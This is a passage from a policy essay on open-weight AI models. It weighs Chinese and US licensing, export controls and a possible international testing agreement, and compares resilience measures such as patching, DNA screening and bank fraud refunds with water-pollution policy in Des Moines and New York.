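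If Americans use Chinese models because they can't get good domestic ones, the government could encourage more domestic releases. Private investors have started funding them. Reflection AI, which calls itself America's open frontier lab, raised $2 billion in late 2025, according to State of AI. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules that penalize open weights at home would hand leadership in open models to other countries.

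The Manhattan Institute proposes giving AI companies antitrust protection in return for publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after it has passed an independent risk evaluation. The proposal includes a schedule because American companies have released open models irregularly. Developers can't plan around the next release, so they choose Qwen or DeepSeek. Several cloud companies can offer the same published model, which pushes its price down towards the cost of computing.

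This costs taxpayers little, but the two conditions conflict. If a model fails its evaluation, either the company misses the date or the evaluators face pressure to pass the model. The plan would probably work best for models a generation behind the leading ones, which are less likely to fail.

A safer domestic model would mainly help honest users. A hospital that switched to one would be less exposed to hijacking. The criminal who wrote to the pensioner wants a model with no safeguards, and he could keep using the Chinese one or remove the safeguards from the American one. If the American models were also better at hacking than the Chinese ones they replaced, the program could add to the danger.

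### What Beijing requires, and what it might

Chinese law is strict about AI services for the Chinese public. Under 2023 rules, a company that offers a chatbot capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. A 2024 technical standard calls for developers to test with at least 2,000 questions and for the model to refuse at least 95% of a sample it should not answer. Much of this concerns politics and other forbidden content. The 2023 rules don't apply to a developer that offers no service to the public in China, so they don't control the publication of weights as such.

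Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop a release, and infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Open models have brought China attention, investment and customers, and they undercut expensive American services. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but also asked for security and controllability. Webster reads this as a sign that the government has not yet settled how to balance the two.

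Webster thinks the Chinese Communist Party is unlikely to close the models because dissidents can use them, although people often expect it to. The most capable models need expensive hardware, and anyone who wants to reach many people in China must still use platforms that check users' identities and monitor their posts. He finds it more plausible that a cyberattack on Chinese interests would lead the Party to close the models.

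There are signs that China is moving toward limits on open models. In July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access, with options as strict as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington research center. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) records that leaders of Chinese AI companies said that month that they felt no government pressure to close their models. In August, Cheung and Wang described an emerging system of tiers in which basic models are free, the most advanced are subject to security review, and the most sensitive are confined to China.

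On October 16 the ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reports these main points:

- Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and other online services.
- Companies that deploy restricted technology abroad would come under the controls, with simpler licensing for open-source exports.
- Technology already in the public domain would stay outside them.

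Under the draft, officials would decide before a model is first published, while their decision can still make a difference. The ministry cited AI that writes malicious software on its own as one reason for the controls. Six days later, an account linked to state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026).

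CNAS, in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, called the draft a potential shift in China's long-standing support for open models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) takes the milder view that Beijing is showing it could cut off the supply but is not doing so. The quick registrations support the milder view for now. Either way, foreign governments should not assume that a Chinese license would protect their citizens, because Beijing could block the export of a harmless model for commercial reasons and approve one that is useful for defrauding Americans.

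### An agreement with China

In September the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that their statements are nearly identical, except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence". On November 10, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails.

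So far this resembles the Mississippi task force, which meets and sets goals but can't compel anyone. A stronger agreement might commit each country to test its own companies' models for a few dangerous abilities and to withhold the weights of any that fail. Hacking is the natural ability to test for first, because a published model can be used to attack Chinese power stations as easily as American ones.

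Such an agreement would be unusually easy to check. Unlike a training run or a military model, which a government can hide, weights released to the world are public, and the other side can download and test them the same day. Detecting a violation couldn't reverse the release, but it could affect the next one. France and other countries with capable developers would also have to join, or the strongest open models might come from them instead.

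### When a license at home still helps

R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only affects who can get it easily. The answer depends largely on how soon a foreign model catches up. Suppose a domestic release would cause $10 million of harm a month for two years, or $240 million in all. Once an equally capable foreign model is available, 90% of the harm from then on would happen even without the domestic release.

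| A foreign equivalent appears | Harm prevented by refusing the release |
|---|---|
| Before the decision | $24 million (10%) |
| 4 months later | $60 million (25%) |
| 12 months later | $132 million (55%) |
| Not within two years | $240 million (100%) |

In the first row, the license mostly moves users to foreign models. For example, if an American company wanted to publish a model no better than K3, refusing the license would lose the company customers and improve safety little. In the lower rows, a refusal improves safety more because no equivalent model is available, but honest users also lose more for the same reason. The regulator still has to judge whether the danger outweighs the benefit.

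Different harms also involve models from different countries. Flux, the image generator behind the surge of deepfake models on Civitai, comes from a German company, and the company that makes Stable Diffusion is in London. European and British rules could bind both companies before their next release, whatever China does about language models. License conditions on how companies test their closed models would also work regardless of what foreign developers publish.

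Restricting access to closed models is more likely to backfire. The day after the June letter to Anthropic, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as open to users everywhere, according to Lawfare. Z.ai must have trained the model well before the letter, so the timing reflects good marketing more than the policy's effect. Still, a foreign customer who had lost access to Fable could now run GLM-5.2 on a private server, where no company would see the requests.

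## Can people be protected without controlling use, and who should pay?

Domestic licenses and international agreements will not keep every capable model away from criminals, but governments can also protect the people criminals target. A bank can stop a suspicious transfer without knowing which model wrote the scam letter behind it, just as a water utility can remove nitrate from river water without knowing which farm it came from. The people who need this protection often have to pay for it themselves.

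### Des Moines reaches the limit of treatment

Des Moines still had to remove farm nitrate from its water after it lost its lawsuit against the drainage districts. Federal rules allow at most 10 milligrams per liter in drinking water, to protect infants from a dangerous blood disorder. In June 2025, nitrate in the area's two rivers neared record levels. The regional water authority, which serves 600,000 people, was already removing nitrate at full capacity, according to Central Iowa Water Works' *CIWW Issues Lawn Watering Ban Effective Immediately*. The authority banned lawn watering for the first time, and the tap water stayed within the federal limit. Lawns use at least 40% of the water it treats, and demand fell by over 30% after the ban, according to Iowa Public Radio's *A lawn watering ban in the Des Moines area* (2025).

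The next year was worse. By June 8, 2026, the Raccoon River had been above 10 milligrams on 136 of the year's 159 days, and the nitrate removal plant had run about 95% of the time (Central Iowa Water Works, *Why has CIWW implemented a lawn watering ban?*, 2026). The authority banned lawn watering again and lifted the last restrictions in late July (NewsRadio 1040 WHO, *Central Iowa Water Works Ends Water Use Restrictions*, 2026).

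The removal plant costs $16,000 a day to run, or about $5.8 million for a full year. The authority could instead spend that money on prevention by paying farmers $40 an acre to plant cover crops, which hold nitrogen in the soil over the winter. That would cover about 146,000 acres, or 6% of the Raccoon's roughly 2.3-million-acre watershed. This would not bring the river below the limit, so treatment is the better value for the authority.

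Treatment in Des Moines does not help other towns or the Gulf of Mexico. Iowa's water systems had 36 nitrate violations in 2025, more than double the number in 2024, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Iowa had twice the drinking water violations for nitrate in 2025* (2026). Cramer's *Experts say reverse osmosis may be effective* (2026) reports that many homeowners are looking into buying their own filters. The authority also plans to spend $344 million on more treatment capacity over the next decade, or about $570 for each person it serves, though it says this is mainly for population growth.

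### New York pays the farmers

New York City protects most of its drinking water at the source instead of filtering it. A 1989 EPA rule requires cities to filter water from rivers and reservoirs unless the source is very clean and well protected. The city gets about 90% of its water from the Catskill and Delaware watersheds upstate, and has held a waiver for them since 1993. To keep the waiver, it bought land, upgraded sewage plants, repaired septic systems and paid for plans to reduce pollution from farms. The farm plans cover more than 128,000 acres, according to *The Future of Filtration Avoidance* (2026), by the city's Department of Environmental Protection.

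| | Protecting the watershed | Filtering the water |
|---|---|---|
| Main cost | About $2.9 billion, spent or committed since the mid-1990s | $20 billion to $40 billion to build a plant |
| Yearly cost | About $100 million, included above | Hundreds of millions of dollars to run the plant |

The department's commissioner gave the construction estimate in 2024 (citymeetings.nyc, *Potential cost and logistics of building a filtration plant*, 2024), and the running cost comes from *Testimony of Lisa Garcia*. Both figures come from a department that wants to keep its waiver. An older estimate by the New York City Independent Budget Office put the plant at $6 billion to $10 billion, but prevention was much cheaper even than that.

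Most farms have joined the voluntary farm program, but the National Academies' *Review of the New York City Watershed Protection Program* (2020) found that phosphorus in farm soils near one reservoir had fallen only slowly. The program counted plans and participants but did not regularly measure water quality. Upgraded sewage plants, by contrast, cut their phosphorus by more than 90%.

New York may also have to build the plant eventually. The waiver comes up for renewal in 2027. An independent panel supports keeping it, but the city's environmental department considers it "more and more likely" that the city will one day have to filter its water. Storms wash organic matter into the reservoirs, where it reacts with chlorine to form harmful chemicals.

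Prevention was cheaper for New York because forest covers most of the watershed, the city could buy land and make rules there, and the alternative was very expensive. Des Moines has no authority over the farmland upstream, but it can remove nitrate fairly cheaply. In both places, water customers pay instead of farmers.

### Four defenses against misuse of AI

Software patching resembles a treatment plant, since a company can fix a flaw once for all its customers, and the fix works whichever model the attacker uses. For example, the man in Zhuhai had his AI agent look for systems with publicly known flaws, so an updated system would have been safe from it. AI can also speed up repairs. In a US government competition that ended in August 2025, AI systems found 54 planted flaws and fixed 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Anthropic's Project Glasswing has since given selected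 organizations early access to Mythos so they can find flaws in important software.

But each customer still has to install the fix. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, lists schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the places with weak defenses, and calls efforts like Glasswing important but insufficient. AI tools that look for intruders can also overwhelm a small security team with false alarms (De Gregorio (2025), *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*).

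Biological defense can start with the companies that make DNA to order. They can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This could stop someone who has good instructions from an AI model but not the material. Companies with about 80% of the world's commercial capacity to make DNA belong to a group whose members promise to screen orders this way. In the United States, a 2024 federal policy told government-funded laboratories to buy only from companies that screen, but it didn't cover private buyers. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy.

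The screening also has gaps. Researchers at MIT placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 companies, and 36 filled them. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft found that AI-redesigned versions of toxins could pass the screening software. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

Fraud controls would help the pensioner most. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers who are tricked into transferring money, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so both have a reason to question odd payments and close criminals' accounts. According to the regulator's early figures, victims got back 88% of the money the rule covered. The rule doesn't cover transfers abroad or cryptocurrency payments, and US federal law generally doesn't require a refund when the customer authorized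 the payment.

Victims of sexual deepfakes have fewer options. A free service called StopNCII calculates a hash of an intimate image on the victim's device, and participating sites block matching copies. This can limit the spread of an image the victim knows about, but a newly generated picture has a different hash, and many of the worst sites don't take part. Compensation is also scarce, since American state compensation funds mainly serve victims of violent crime and usually don't replace stolen savings.

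### Are four to seven months enough?

New abilities usually appear in closed models first, so defenders get some warning before anyone can download a model with them. In a 2025 essay, Helen Toner of CSET called this period an "adaptation buffer" and argued that governments should use it to prepare instead of trying to stop the spread altogether. AISI measured the lag at four to seven months for hacking.

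Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches can help test whether that is long enough for patching. It tracked how quickly organizations repaired flaws that criminals were known to be exploiting. Thirty days after a fix became available, 85% of the flaws were still unpatched. The share fell to 47% at 60 days, 20% at 180 days and 8% after a year. The table assumes that a closed model finds a flaw on its first day and that the software's maker takes the customary 90 days to write a fix. It shows how many systems would still be unpatched when an open-weight model could find the same flaw, with values between Verizon's dates estimated along a straight line.

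| Time to write the fix | Still open after 4 months | Still open after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 85% | About a third |
| 7 days, with AI help | About a third | Just under a fifth |

Writing fixes faster helps a great deal, but even the best case leaves nearly one system in five vulnerable. Hospitals and schools with nobody to install updates probably have a disproportionate share of those systems. The data predate today's AI tools, which may also speed up installation. But organizations had reason to treat these flaws as urgent, so they may take longer to patch others.

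The buffer looks less adequate for biology. Nobody has measured the lag for biological skills separately, and a software update can't protect people from a disease. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to emergency approval, which was a record. An international program aims to cut this to 100 days, which would fit into the buffer, but the work can't start until scientists have identified the pathogen. A few months is enough time to update screening software or buy masks, but probably not to pass a law that makes every DNA company screen, unless legislators have the bill ready.

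### Resilience, and attacks that outrun it

Kapoor and Narayanan call this kind of preparation resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They have since founded a research group with a coauthor to work on it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience "the most neglected component today" among defenses against AI risks and want it to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for measures that don't depend on keeping models from people who would misuse them.

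Their best evidence comes from computer security. For years, anyone could download automated tools that found software flaws on a scale no human can match. Defenders used the same tools and had an advantage because they could examine their own systems more closely than outsiders could. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were rough. For a while, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. But they think restrictions on AI would gain only a few months, and that gaining more time would require steadily harsher restrictions.

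The journalist Derek Thompson, whom they were replying to, thinks AI is different because its dangerous abilities can emerge without even the developers expecting them. He concludes that this could justify government limits on what companies release, since defenders can't prepare for an attack that nobody has imagined.

Some familiar attacks can also do serious harm before defenders can respond. A new virus could spread around the world before a vaccine exists, and a humiliating fake does much of its damage within hours of reaching a victim's classmates. The history of software tools offers little evidence about such cases, because software defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers use them. For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan propose acting earlier, for example by screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials. That is sensible, but it also works by restricting access to something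 dangerous, in this case DNA that an attacker has to buy rather than a file that anyone can copy.

The two sides are closer on testing. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay accepts that good evaluations before release could give defenders more time. Özcan and colleagues likewise want governments to invest in preparedness alongside rules on release.

Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why governments neglect resilience. Resilience needs money from legislators and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. They see an advantage in the fact that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. But this means hospitals, banks and taxpayers pay instead.

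### Letting a factory pay a farm

Water law can make a regulated source pay for reductions elsewhere through pollution trading. A factory or sewage plant that must cut its discharge pays farmers to cut theirs. In the example river, the factories discharge 6 tons a year and must cut that to 5. Suppose new equipment would cost them $60,000 a year, while farmers can keep a ton out of the river for $10,000.

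Regulators often require two tons of farm reductions for each ton a factory doesn't cut, because runoff is hard to measure and a farm practice may work less well than expected. The factories would therefore pay farmers $20,000 for two tons and save $40,000.

| | Factories (tons) | Farms (tons) | River (tons) | Cost to factories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New equipment | 5 | 40 | 45 | $60,000 |
| Two-to-one trade | 6 | 38 | 44 | $20,000 |

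The river ends up cleaner, and if the farm practices worked only half as well as planned, it would be no dirtier than with the new equipment.

Few such trades take place. GAO reported in 2017 that 11 states had programs for trading nutrient pollution in 2014, and that three of them accounted for most of the trades. One main reason is weak demand. A factory buys reductions only if its permit requires a cut, and the EPA study of pollution budgets found that most existing permits already satisfied the new limits. The other main reason is that farms' reductions are hard to measure. Someone has to find willing farmers, write contracts and inspect the fields, which could use up much of the $40,000 saving. The factory also usually remains responsible if a farmer fails to make the promised reduction.

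Trading also can't raise more than the factories owe. In this case, it removes two tons of farm runoff, but the river's budget requires the farms to cut 22 tons.

### A levy on licensed developers

Copying pollution trading exactly would be a bad idea for AI, because a developer could skip a safety test by paying for a hospital's software patches. Those patches don't make up for a model that helps someone build a weapon. A levy would avoid this, because licensed developers would pay it in addition to meeting their safety duties.

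Even a small levy could raise useful sums. If licensed developers had combined revenue of $200 billion a year, a 0.5% levy would raise $1 billion. Split evenly among America's roughly 6,000 hospitals and 13,000 school districts, that would give each about $53,000, enough to pay for outside help with updates but not for a full-time security engineer. If Anthropic passed the whole levy on to customers, Fable 5's $50 output price would rise by 25 cents. GLM-5.2 already costs only $4.40, so few customers would switch because of the extra 25 cents.

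Developers could fairly object that they would be paying for other people's releases. A company that has never published any weights would help pay for harm caused with Moonshot's models, while Moonshot itself might pay nothing. The levy would also have the same gaps as the licensing thresholds, whether it was based on revenue or on training compute.

Congress has made an industry pay for harm that its individual members didn't cause. Starting in 1980, it taxed oil and chemical companies to help clean up toxic sites, including ones whose owners had disappeared. The taxes lapsed at the end of 1995, general taxpayers took over much of the cost, and Congress brought the taxes back in 2021 and 2022. The case for taxing licensed AI developers in the same way is that they profit from the technology, can afford to pay and cause some of the harm themselves. The case is weaker for harm from old or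 foreign models, and taxpayers could reasonably cover that share of the cost, since nearly everyone benefits from secure hospitals.

Another drawback of a flat levy is that a careful developer pays as much as a careless one with the same revenue. The British refund rule works better in this respect because a bank that stops more fraud pays less, even though the banks didn't commit the fraud either.
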